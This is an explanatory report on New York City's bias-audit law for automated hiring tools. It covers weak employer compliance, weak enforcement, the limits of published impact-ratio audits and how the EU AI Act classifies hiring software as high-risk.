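In the department's example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. According to the city's official guidance, the law requires no specific action after such a result, but employers must still obey federal, state and city discrimination laws. The department passes complaints of discrimination to the city's human rights commission.

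The bill's text required only that a bias audit take place. Newspaper readers could easily have expected a stronger rule, because O'Brien (2021), in *A new bill would limit employers’ use of A.I. hiring tools*, reported for the Associated Press that the bill would ban tools unless an audit could show that they wouldn't discriminate.

Campaigners had objected to this in 2020, when the Council was considering an earlier version of the law. Cahn (2020), of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), testified that a company whose audit revealed bias could go on selling its product. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020) opposed the bill because it would "give cover to vendors" of discriminatory systems. In a letter to the Council (S.T.O.P., 2020), civil rights and labour groups asked for a duty to remedy disparate impact and to consider less discriminatory alternatives.

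Auditors' clients nonetheless care about the 0.8 figure. In nine of the interviews by Groves and colleagues, auditors brought up the four-fifths rule as a flawed target they had to address to satisfy clients. The clients' concern gives vendors a reason to improve the ratio at the median, even if nothing changes at the cut-offs employers use.

### How the scope narrowed

The 2020 bill would have required vendors to provide bias audits before selling hiring tools (Maurer, 2020, *New York City Considers Regulating AI Hiring Tools*). The law the Council passed in November 2021 put that duty on employers instead.

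Interviewees who knew the drafting process told Groves and colleagues that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition of an AEDT. Groves and colleagues call the "substantially assist" language a last-minute addition. The published texts support this account only in part. The phrase is in the 2021 law, and the department's first draft already contained the three-part test. Companies may well have lobbied before that draft appeared, but the later changes to the test were small. The first draft also covered tools used to "modify" a conclusion, and the department dropped "or modify" in December 2022. If a score moves a candidate from second to fifth on a recruiter's list, the employer can now argue that it did not use the score to overrule anyone.

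The department widened the scope elsewhere in the final version. Both drafts had covered only models that developers refined through cross-validation or with separate training and testing data, which are standard ways to check a model on cases it hasn't seen. The department removed that condition, which would have let a vendor avoid the law by skipping these checks.

The Council wrote the EEO-1 categories into the 2021 law, and the department added no others. An auditor may also test for bias by age, disability or religion, but the law does not require it.

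Groves and colleagues analysed the 46 comments the department received in January 2023 on its second draft. Thirteen came from civil society, including some of the study's authors, and ten from system developers and employment platforms. Unions were barely represented. Civil society groups often asked the department to remove the "substantially assist" criterion, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and generally found the law too broad and burdensome. One platform proposed that an internal team do the audit instead of an independent auditor.

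Some employers objected on practical grounds. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, told DCWP that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year and needed data analytics to process them. It feared that the ten-day notice period would prolong staff shortages. Another commenter wanted the law to cover only AI and machine learning, not "statistical modelling" or "data analytics".

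A third defended the tools themselves, arguing that a recruiter may reject a CV after ten seconds and keep no record of why. This is a serious objection to a law that covers only software, because an employer that returns to human screening no longer needs an audit.

### Why employers carry the duty

The city placed the duty on employers partly because it has little power over vendors based elsewhere. Groves and colleagues add that employment law generally concerns decisions that employers make, such as hiring and firing. Judging by the 2020 bill, the city could have tried to regulate sales to local employers instead, though vendors might have challenged that in court.

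Each employer must make sure that a valid audit exists, even though the audit may depend on another party's records. Vendors worry about exposing proprietary systems and sensitive data, and auditors reported that non-disclosure agreements between vendors and clients sometimes prevented auditors from getting the data they needed. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversarial party in the process and had to be "kind of aggressive" to obtain the data. Vendors may commission audits of their own tools, and several have done so without being legally required to, but the employer is still responsible.

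Groves and colleagues suggest that future laws place audit duties on vendors or hiring platforms. A vendor could publish impact ratios for a range of cut-offs. An employer that interviews the top 10% could then look up the ratio for that cut-off, although it would still be based on other employers' applicants as well as its own.

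## Why have so few employers published an audit?

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, researchers looked for bias audits from 391 employers and found 18. *Null Compliance*, the resulting study by Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports, concludes that outsiders can't tell whether most of the other employers were breaking the law or the law didn't apply to them.

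### The search

The researchers gave 155 Cornell students an hour of training and asked them to search as a job seeker would. A student spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for an audit or a notice about an AEDT. The students saved anything that might be relevant, and the researchers removed the false positives. Because the students didn't apply for any jobs, they couldn't see notices that an employer sends only to applicants.

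| Employers | Number | Audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents.

The researchers drew the 391 employers at random from a list of 511, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates. Employers that mainly hire for shops or warehouses may behave differently. The list also included employers from a pilot search, which had found audits from 14 employers in the law's first month. If all 14 were on the list, the random draw would have picked about 11 of them, so more than half of the 18 audits may have come from employers the researchers already knew had published one. The 5% rate is therefore probably too high for the other employers on the list.

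Even the audits that existed were hard to find, which made it harder for applicants to use them to avoid biased tools. Students who found nothing had clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, some employers put the audit in a website footer, a list of frequently asked questions or a drop-down menu.

### Null compliance

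The study uses the term null compliance for a state in which outsiders cannot tell whether a company that published nothing broke the law or was never covered. The researchers list seven possible reasons for finding nothing, and the legal position differs between them:

| Reason for finding nothing | Legal position |
|---|---|
| The employer doesn't use an AEDT | Lawful |
| It uses one but hasn't heard of the law | Violation, if the law covers the tool |
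| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Lawful only if it is right |
| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor | Violation, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to limit legal risk | Violation, if it uses the tool |
| It sends notices by email or post | Lawful for the notice, but the audit summary must still be online |
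| It has published the documents where searchers didn't find them | Doubtful, because the summary must be clear and conspicuous |

An employer that hasn't published an audit may be breaking the law without trying to evade it, for example because the market for auditors is new and it hasn't found one. Or it may have legally avoided the requirement by keeping its tool outside the law's scope.

The same search result is therefore compatible with very different levels of obedience. Here are two invented breakdowns of the 267 employers with jobs in the city:

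| | Everyone obeys | Most covered employers disobey |
|---|---|---|
| No hiring tool | 100 | 40 |
| Tool outside the law's scope | 153 | 27 |
| Tool covered by the law | 14 | 200 |
| Audits published | 14 | 14 |
| Share of covered employers that published | 100% | 7% |

Counting more websites wouldn't show which breakdown is closer to the truth, because the number of employers the law covers is unknown. Even a published audit doesn't prove that the law covers the employer. One company posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't an AEDT.

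Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask what the students might have missed. Of the 26 that completed its survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. But only about 7% of the employers contacted took part, and one that was knowingly breaking the law would have had little reason to say so. An employer could also say the law didn't apply because it had no tool, or because it had one but gave its score little weight. One company said it used AEDTs elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply. This is a change in behaviour, but not necessarily safety work.

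### The penalty and the cost of a bad result

The city can fine an employer $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. At the top rate, a violation that lasts all year would cost $547,500, which *Null Compliance* gives as the theoretical maximum. The paper also finds the law unclear on whether violations are counted by tool, applicant or job posting, so the total could be higher if the city counted every applicant.

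Under the compliance inequality, C + L < p × F, an employer publishes an audit only if doing so costs less than the penalty it expects for staying silent. The table uses the costs from the earlier example, $30,000 for the audit and $70,000 in extra expected claims after a bad result, and assumes that a good result adds no liability. It shows how likely detection would have to be before publishing became the cheaper choice:

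| Penalty if caught | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 a day for a year ($547,500) | 5% | 18% |
| $500 a day for a year ($182,500) | 16% | 55% |
| $1,500 a day for 30 days ($45,000) | 67% | Publishing always costs more |

The daily rates come from the law, but the costs are invented, and none of the four terms is known for a typical employer. The price of an audit depends on the tool and the data, and the liability depends on lawsuits that may never be filed. In one case, a tutoring company paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a federal claim that its software rejected older applicants, but Local Law 144 doesn't require a test for age bias. The chance of detection and the likely fine depend on the enforcing agency, and employers have very little experience with it to judge by.

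An employer that has paid $30,000 for an audit can't recover the money by keeping the result private. Publishing a good result then costs nothing more, but publishing a bad one adds $70,000 in expected claims. Published audits should therefore make the tools in use look better than they are, and there is some evidence that they do. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. About 98% therefore met the threshold, although the study reports 96%, which doesn't match its own count. Auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it.

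These two findings conflict less than they seem to. The 18 employers had published 13 different audits, with an average of about 30 ratios each. The nine ratios below 0.8 could all have come from one audit or from nine different ones, so anywhere from one to nine of the 13 audited tools could have had a low ratio for some group. The auditors' accounts are better evidence that employers withhold bad results, because the auditors had seen it happen. The researchers also knew of an employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer didn't answer their questions, and it may have stopped using the tool in the city.

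### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the review found the enforcement "ineffective".

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, which is a weak method for this law because an applicant who never got a notice may not know that software scored her. Applicants who wanted to complain probably had trouble doing so. When the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's public information line, about AEDTs, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was advised to send the complaint to the employer accused of the violation.

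The department received "very few" complaints in those two years, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it hadn't examined why complaints were so rare, and the phone line lost three in four calls, so the low number of complaints can't show that employers were obeying the law.

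The department checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. These violations are unproven, and one company may account for several, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the department's reviewers missed a good deal. According to DLA Piper, they hadn't used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

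How the department chose the companies may matter more than how well it reviewed them. Timko and Schmidt explain that the 32 names came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the department was checking employers that had at least tried to comply, and it couldn't catch one that had published nothing. Officials could find a fault in a published audit, but an employer that didn't publish one faced little risk of a penalty unless someone complained. In terms of the compliance inequality, publishing may even have raised an employer's chance of a penalty.

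Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga had told the City Council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She promised to continue an "education-first approach". Education may help employers that haven't heard of the law, but it does little about those whose lawyers have read it and decided to keep a bad audit private.

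The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route and track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools in its investigations. It declined to study why complaints were rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These refusals leave the largest gap open, because better complaint handling won't uncover violations that nobody knows to report.

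Sources disagree about whether the department could do more under the existing law. *Null Compliance* says that Local Law 144 gives the department no power to investigate proactively or to demand records. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller thinks the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely uses it. The review of 32 companies shows that officials can at least read websites without waiting for a complaint. But they would need an employer's internal records or cooperation to find out how much weight it gives a score.

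### Enforcement in 2026

Soon after the Comptroller's report, Zohran Mamdani, then the incoming mayor, chose Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, as the department's new commissioner. In Streetsblog NYC's *Mamdani appoints pro labor lawyer to run worker protection agency* (2025), Mamdani blames a lack of funding for the city's failure to enforce many of its laws and promises to double the department's funding.

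The increase so far is smaller, and hiring takes time. In March, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026) described a preliminary budget of $74.7 million, with 484 authorised posts and 425 active staff. By late May, Levine reported a budget of $78.5 million and 561 authorised posts, but only 409 active staff. The department is due to gain 181 posts by fiscal year 2029, at a cost of $17.9 million, about a quarter of the preliminary budget. Levine said the first 77 would help put major new laws into effect, so Local Law 144, passed in 2021, may have to wait.

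The department has become more aggressive, but Levine's two budget testimonies list no cases under Local Law 144 among the many they describe. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) doesn't include the law among the department's priorities either. In September, the department won a record settlement from DoorDash (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers*, 2026). Its other cases in 2026 include actions over false advertising, late changes to fast-food workers' schedules and illegal fees that employment agencies charged job seekers.

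The department has since given AI a higher priority. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine set out an AI strategy in the autumn that emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert from November, says that the department has a new research and analytics division for complex investigations and that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. But as of early December 2026, the city doesn't appear to have announced a penalty or lawsuit under Local Law 144. The Comptroller's report described enforcement actions as rare, so the department may have acted against some employers without publicity, but private warnings do little to change what other employers expect.

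### Weak enforcement or the scope test?

Weak enforcement is well documented, but its effect on publication is harder to establish. When the students searched in October and November 2023, employers had only a few months' experience of the department and couldn't have known what the Comptroller would find two years later. Employers' lawyers could still have guessed that a law enforced mainly through complaints carried little risk. Weak enforcement also better explains why some employers paid for audits and then withheld them, because an employer that thought the law didn't cover its tool would have had less reason to commission one.

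Whether the law applies depends largely on how much weight an employer gives the tool's score. This scope test could explain why few employers have published an audit, even among those that want to obey the law, and more inspectors wouldn't change that. The explanation fits the survey, in which nearly all the employers that answered thought the law didn't apply to them.

The two problems also reinforce each other. The scope test makes violations slow to establish, and as long as officials don't ask, an employer can claim to be outside the law without proving it. The scope test seems the more basic problem, because even an active agency would have to examine each employer's hiring process to enforce the law. But the evidence doesn't show whether most of the employers that haven't published an audit are actually outside the law or are only using the test as an excuse.

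To find out, the department could ask a few large vendors which employers in the city use their ranking tools, then pick 100 of those employers at random from the ones that have published no audit. It would need their written hiring procedures and their records of scores and decisions. If most of the 100 gave another criterion more weight than the score, the scope test would be the main cause. If most relied chiefly on the score, the main cause would be unpunished violations of the law. The decision records would matter more than the written procedures, because an employer can write down a weight of 40% for the score while its recruiters reject almost everyone the tool ranks low.

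The city could run a cheaper test by sending warning letters to a random half of the tools' users and comparing how many in each half published an audit over the next six months. If many more of those that received letters did so, that would suggest that employers had known, or could easily find out, that the law covered them and had seen no reason to comply. If they replied mainly with explanations of why the law didn't apply, the city would have a better case for rewriting the part of the law that defines its scope. *Null Compliance* recommends extending the law to any system that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the output, and requiring employers to file their audits in a common repository. Officials could then compare a vendor's customer list with the repository to see which audits were missing.

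## Can a published audit show whether a hiring tool discriminates?

Published audits are the best public evidence of how hiring tools treat different groups, and Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect all of them. From July 2023 they spent hundreds of hours searching employers' careers pages, privacy policies and job advertisements, as well as auditors' websites. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting each combination of tool and job as a separate audit. They concluded that the audits were inadequate for judging whether a tool was biased, even when the auditor had followed the law.

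### What the audits contain

The collection contains only what employers, vendors and auditors chose to publish, so it isn't a random sample of hiring tools. It covers about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data from real applicants and 16% used test data. The researchers couldn't tell which kind the other 9% used. Some of the test data had little to do with the tool. One auditor made up the applicants' scores with a random number generator. If every applicant gets a random score, about half of each large group will score above the median, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 no matter how the tool would have scored real people. In another audit, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

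Reports from different employers also appeared to repeat the same results. Gerchick and colleagues found matching figures in audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted for tools from HireVue, a large vendor of hiring assessments. DCI Consulting Group did all of these audits. The employers may have pooled their data, which the law allows. But someone who reads JetBlue's audit to learn about its hiring may be looking mostly at other companies' applicants. The repeats also mean that the 116 audits contain less independent evidence than 116 audits of separate data would.

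In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1. The law compares every group with the most selected one, so no ratio should exceed 1. Most of these audits were DCI's work on HireVue tools, and its way of combining data sometimes made a different group the basis for comparison. This can hide a low ratio. If a tool advances 60% of Asian applicants, 50% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.70 when compared with Asian applicants and 0.84 when compared with white applicants.

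Comparing a tool's annual audits may not show whether it is improving. Of the 25 reports the researchers found for 2023, 13 had a counterpart for 2024. Some of the newer reports seemed to use data from the same period as the old ones, and without a version number, a reader couldn't tell whether the vendor had changed the tool. A higher ratio in the second year might mean that the vendor had fixed the tool or only that different people had applied.

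### Why most ratios pass and half of audits contain a low one

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. *Null Compliance* reported that 96% of the ratios in a different collection of audits passed. Both figures could be true of the same collection, because the first is a share of audits and the second is a share of ratios.

A full audit under the law has 23 ratios across sex, race and their combinations. If each had a 3.2% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, then:

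chance of at least one low ratio = 1 − 0.968²³ ≈ 0.53

Almost 97% of the ratios would pass, but 53% of the audits would still contain at least one low ratio. Real ratios aren't independent, because a tool that disadvantages Black applicants will usually have low ratios for Black men or Black women too. Gerchick and colleagues also counted the results for sex, race and combinations of the two as separate sets, and 23% of these sets contained a low ratio. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone.

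Vendors will prefer to quote the share of ratios that fall below 0.8, and critics will prefer the share of audits with at least one such ratio. Neither figure is the share of tools that discriminate, because small groups often have low ratios by chance. If a tool gives every applicant a 50% chance of advancing, there is still about a 10% chance that fewer than 12 applicants in a group of 30 will advance. That group's ratio would then be below 0.8 if the most selected group advances at 50%. In an audit with ten separate groups of that size, the chance of at least one low ratio would be about 65%.

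In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white rate. The rest had no clear pattern, and chance may explain some of them. Chance would be a much less likely explanation for a low ratio in a group of several thousand people.

### Missing race and sex data

Applicants often don't state their race or sex, and the law forbids auditors to guess. As a result, 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants, and several left out far more people than they included. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much including the missing applicants could change each result.

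Let A be the number of applicants known to belong to a group, S the number of them who advanced, and x the number of applicants whose group is unknown. The group's selection rate would be lowest if all the unknown applicants belonged to it and none of them advanced. It would be highest if they all belonged to it and all advanced:

S / (A + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (S + x) / (A + x)

If the other groups' selection rates stay the same, dividing both ends of the range by the rate of the most selected group gives the lowest and highest possible impact ratios.

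Suppose an audit covers 1,000 white applicants, of whom 500 advanced, and 200 Black applicants, of whom 90 advanced. The published ratio for Black applicants is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. Another 120 people didn't state their race:

| Assumption about the 120 people | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All are Black | 0.56 | 1.31 |
| 20 are Black, the same share as among the known applicants | 0.82 | 1.00 |

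Under the first assumption, the true value could be below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios that the researchers could check. This assumption is extreme and can't hold for every group at once, because the same missing people can't all be both Black and Asian. For very small groups, the assumption allows almost any result. If an audit includes five Pacific Islanders and 100 people of unknown race, the ratio for Pacific Islanders could be close to zero or well above 1. The 70% is therefore a measure of how little the audits rule out, not an estimate of how many tools fail.

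The figure falls to 28% under the second assumption, that people who withhold their race have the same racial mix as those who state it. Gerchick and colleagues thought this unlikely after reviewing research on how employers collect this data. Even the 28% depends on a pessimistic assumption, because the lower bound still treats all the missing members of a group as rejected.

Auditors could often narrow the range without collecting new data, because the tool has also processed the applicants with missing data. If the auditor in the example reported that 60 of these 120 applicants had advanced, at most 60 of them could be rejected Black applicants. The lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.56 to 0.69, and the highest would fall from 1.31 to 1.15. The law requires auditors to publish the number of people with missing data, but not how many of them advanced.

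### Pooled results and individual jobs

Even with complete data, an audit can miss discrimination in one job if it combines results from many jobs. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, tested this with records from pymetrics, a vendor that has job applicants play short online games measuring traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to pick out applicants who played like the client's current employees in the role. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

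Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants:

pooled impact ratio = 0.525 / 0.583 = 0.90

That passes the four-fifths rule comfortably. According to Fortune (2026), pymetrics had pooled its applicants in the same way and found no disparity that would attract legal scrutiny.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if the group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. For the second condition they calculated:

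z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

s₁ is the selection rate of the group selected most often, s₂ is the rate of the group being tested, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in those groups, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. A z of at least 1.96 is treated as significant. If a model recommends 50 of 100 white applicants and 37 of 100 Black applicants, the ratio of the selection rates is 0.74 but z is 1.85, so the position doesn't count. With twice as many applicants in each group and the same rates, z would be 2.62 and the position would count.

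Because hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms, the researchers also applied a correction meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions they flagged. With the correction, 82 of 772 positions (10.6%) had adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with 17.6% without it. Those 82 positions received about 26% of the applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions had adverse impact, but the shortfall was larger, at 29,320 applications, because far more Asian people had applied.

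An invented vendor with ten jobs shows how the pooled ratio can pass:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of nine jobs | 58 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 0.95 |
| The tenth job | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 |
| All ten jobs | 582 of 1,000 | 525 of 1,000 | 0.90 |

If a hiring tool disadvantages Black applicants for one of ten jobs, fairer treatment in the other nine doesn't help those applicants. Bommasani and colleagues argue that federal guidelines call for a separate analysis of each job, because the guidelines are meant to identify discrimination by a particular employer. New York City's guidance doesn't address whether audits should analyze jobs separately, and its worked example appears to merge all the data.

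Equal selection rates overall can hide a gap between men and women in some jobs. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examines about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies at Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff search a commercial platform and draw up shortlists. Men and women did equally well overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women were shortlisted at 78.6% of the men's rate. The data don't show how much of this gap came from the software and how much from the staff. The records also included nobody aged 55 or over, although that age group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. An audit that compares selection rates can't detect the exclusion of people who are missing from the data.

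The pymetrics results end before New York began enforcing its law, so they can't show whether the law changed anything. About 62% of applicants didn't report belonging to one of the four racial groups in the study. Bommasani and colleagues think this led them to undercount adverse impact, partly because they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They may be right, but if applicants who report their race differ from those who don't, the error could go either way. Many applicants also lived outside the United States. Finally, pymetrics assesses applicants with games, and tools that read résumés may behave differently.

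More importantly, the researchers had no data on whether the scores predicted job performance. An employer could defend its use of the scores under Title VII by showing that they did, so the results for the 82 positions justify an investigation but don't prove violations.

A vendor could also harm applicants in a way that impact ratios don't measure, by shutting the same people out of many jobs even if every group's ratio were exactly 1. In the records, 4% of people who applied for ten positions were recommended for none of them, which was more than chance would produce if the models' decisions had been independent.

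### What the vendor's own testing achieved

pymetrics had not ignored the four-fifths rule. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) said that it "proactively" removed bias from each algorithm to comply with federal rules. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, checked this claim in 2020 by examining the company's code. The company funded the audit through a grant to the researchers' university, and four of its employees were co-authors, though the university team kept editorial control.

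Before releasing a model, pymetrics ran it on a "bias group", usually more than 10,000 past players with equal numbers from each protected group. The lowest group pass rate had to be at least 80% of the highest. If a model failed, the company looked for another version, and if none passed, it released nothing. The auditors tried to get a biased model through by feeding the system manipulated training data. The test caught every biased model, and in some cases the system corrected the bias itself. This was safety work because it changed or blocked models before anyone used them on applicants.

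But the people who apply for a particular job may differ from the bias group. The 1,746 positions in the later study shared 555 models, so one model could pass the company's test and then produce very different ratios in two applicant pools. Wilson and colleagues saw this risk but took some reassurance from the company's statement that it also tested models on real applicants after release and replaced those that failed. Their audit did not cover this later testing, and the 82 positions suggest that the testing missed problems or caught them late.

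Nobody has compared the company's models with versions built without the test, so it is hard to say how much bias its effort prevented. That effort may partly explain the high pooled ratio. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths" Rule*, warn that new problems arise when developers build models to meet such tests, including the risk of gaming. The target can mislead even without gaming. Pymetrics met it for the test population, but the ratio was still too low among real applicants for some jobs.

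The legal definition also limited what the company tested. Wilson and colleagues report that the company was interested in examining combinations of race and sex, but federal regulators didn't recognise these as protected groups. The company could have faced a legal challenge if it had chosen a less accurate model to meet a standard that wasn't in the regulations, so the audit left the combinations out. Bommasani and colleagues later found that about 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women.

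### Is a partial number better than none?

The auditing firm Eticas, which sells software for Local Law 144 audits, has defended the law while criticising its method. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, call the law an important step toward making independent audits standard practice. Researchers can criticise a flawed audit only if somebody publishes it, and Gerchick and colleagues would have had little to study without the law. A low ratio also gives journalists, lawyers and officials a starting point for an investigation.

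A published number is useful if it should change a reader's opinion of the tool. The audit with random scores is useless by this standard, because a fair tool and a biased one would get the same result. A pooled ratio of 0.90 from real applicants is more informative, since it makes a large gap across all the vendor's jobs unlikely. But Black applicants wouldn't have learned about the 82 positions from it. A low ratio for a large group would be the most informative result, but it is also the one an employer has most reason to withhold.

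Published audit results can also do harm if people trust them too much. Gerchick and colleagues found a dashboard that marked every result green, although the audit had used only test data. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The harm from false reassurance is plausible but unmeasured, because these examples show only how companies present the results, not whether applicants believe them.

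The defence works for audits that use real applicants and make clear whom the figures leave out. An audit based on invented scores is probably worse than no audit, because the employer can post it even though readers learn nothing from it.

### Proposed changes

The easiest improvements would require auditors to publish information they already have. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes nine items for every audit report, none of which requires an institution to collect more demographic data. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to publish the range of possible ratios and the selection rate of people with missing data. They would also require the tool's version number, an explanation of how the auditor combined the data, and ratios across the whole range of scores as well as at the median. Employers would file each audit in a public repository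 in a machine-readable format and keep old audits available.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino would limit audit data to the past 12 months of hiring relevant to New York, which would rule out invented scores. They would also stop auditors from leaving out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. To discourage dishonest reporting, they suggest that regulators rerun a small random share of audited systems with the developers and auditors present. That would cost the city more than reading published reports, but employers would know that the data behind their figures might be checked.

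Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring adverse impact for each position. This would probably do the most to reveal discrimination that current audits hide, but each position needs enough applicants. In their data, more than half of the positions had too few applicants known to be Black for a test, and small samples produce false alarms and missed disparities. Auditors could publish the pooled ratio next to the results for every position with enough applicants, and combine the remaining positions only when they are similar and use the same model.

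None of these measurements would require anyone to repair a tool. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit before they use a tool, and requiring each report to state who reviewed the results and what the company changed because of them. If the company told the truth, a reader could then see whether it had repaired a tool with a ratio of 0.7 or only published the result.

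Bommasani and colleagues also ask legislators to consider giving researchers a legal right to data from hiring vendors, similar to the access that EU law requires from very large online platforms. The vendor pymetrics supplied its records voluntarily and had no veto over the findings. The researchers worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data, since a vendor that refuses access doesn't have to explain a figure like 10.6%.

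## How does the EU AI Act decide what is high-risk and what must be tested?

The EU AI Act classes software that ranks job applicants as high-risk because of what employers use it for, regardless of its error rate or impact ratios. Before selling the software, the developer must test it, deal with the faults found and declare that it meets the Act's requirements. A high-risk system has to be good enough, but the developer mostly decides what to measure and what counts as good enough, whereas New York City's bias audit has a fixed measure and no pass mark. The EU duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can yet observe how companies comply.

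### Bans, high-risk systems and lighter duties

The Act bans some practices outright. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text, shows that these practices include building facial recognition databases from images scraped indiscriminately off the internet and predicting crimes solely from people's profiles or personalities. A few bans depend on harm. For example, the ban on manipulative techniques covers only systems that cause "significant harm" or are reasonably likely to.

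Most of the Act's other bans apply without any evidence of harm. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer its workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. If a shop uses the same software on its customers, the system is legal but high-risk.

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is that it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by an EU safety law listed in Annex I, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The second is that its developer intends it for a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, exam marking, credit scoring or decisions on asylum claims.

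Outside these categories, the Act mostly requires companies to be open about their use of AI. A chatbot's developer must make sure users know they are talking to software, and a business that publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Developers of most other systems have almost no duties under the Act, although general-purpose models have their own rules.

### A list in place of a measurement

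Lawmakers made a rough judgment in advance about the risk of whole categories of use, so nobody has to estimate the probability or severity of harm to classify a system. Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A system that a developer intends for one of these uses is high-risk unless an exemption applies.

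Because the Act lists high-risk uses, a developer can look up its product before writing any code, and an official can check the answer without data on anyone the system has affected. But a list can only approximate harm. This one covers AI that prices life or health insurance but not car insurance. It also covers credit scoring but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. A customer whose account a bank wrongly freezes for suspected fraud may well be worse off than one who is wrongly refused a small loan.

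The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list after considering eleven factors, such as how many people a system affects, whether they can avoid it, whether its effects are reversible and whether it has already caused harm. The Act does not assign weights to these factors. A new use must fall within one of the Act's eight high-risk areas and pose a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, would have to amend the Act to cover a harmful use outside those areas.

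For products, the Act relies on older safety laws to determine what is dangerous. Amendments in 2026 narrowed this high-risk category by clarifying what counts as a safety component. Software that keeps lift doors from closing on a passenger counts, but software that assigns lifts to calls only to shorten waiting times doesn't, unless its failure would endanger someone. Under the amendments, the Act's requirements also no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

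### Exemptions and three hiring tools

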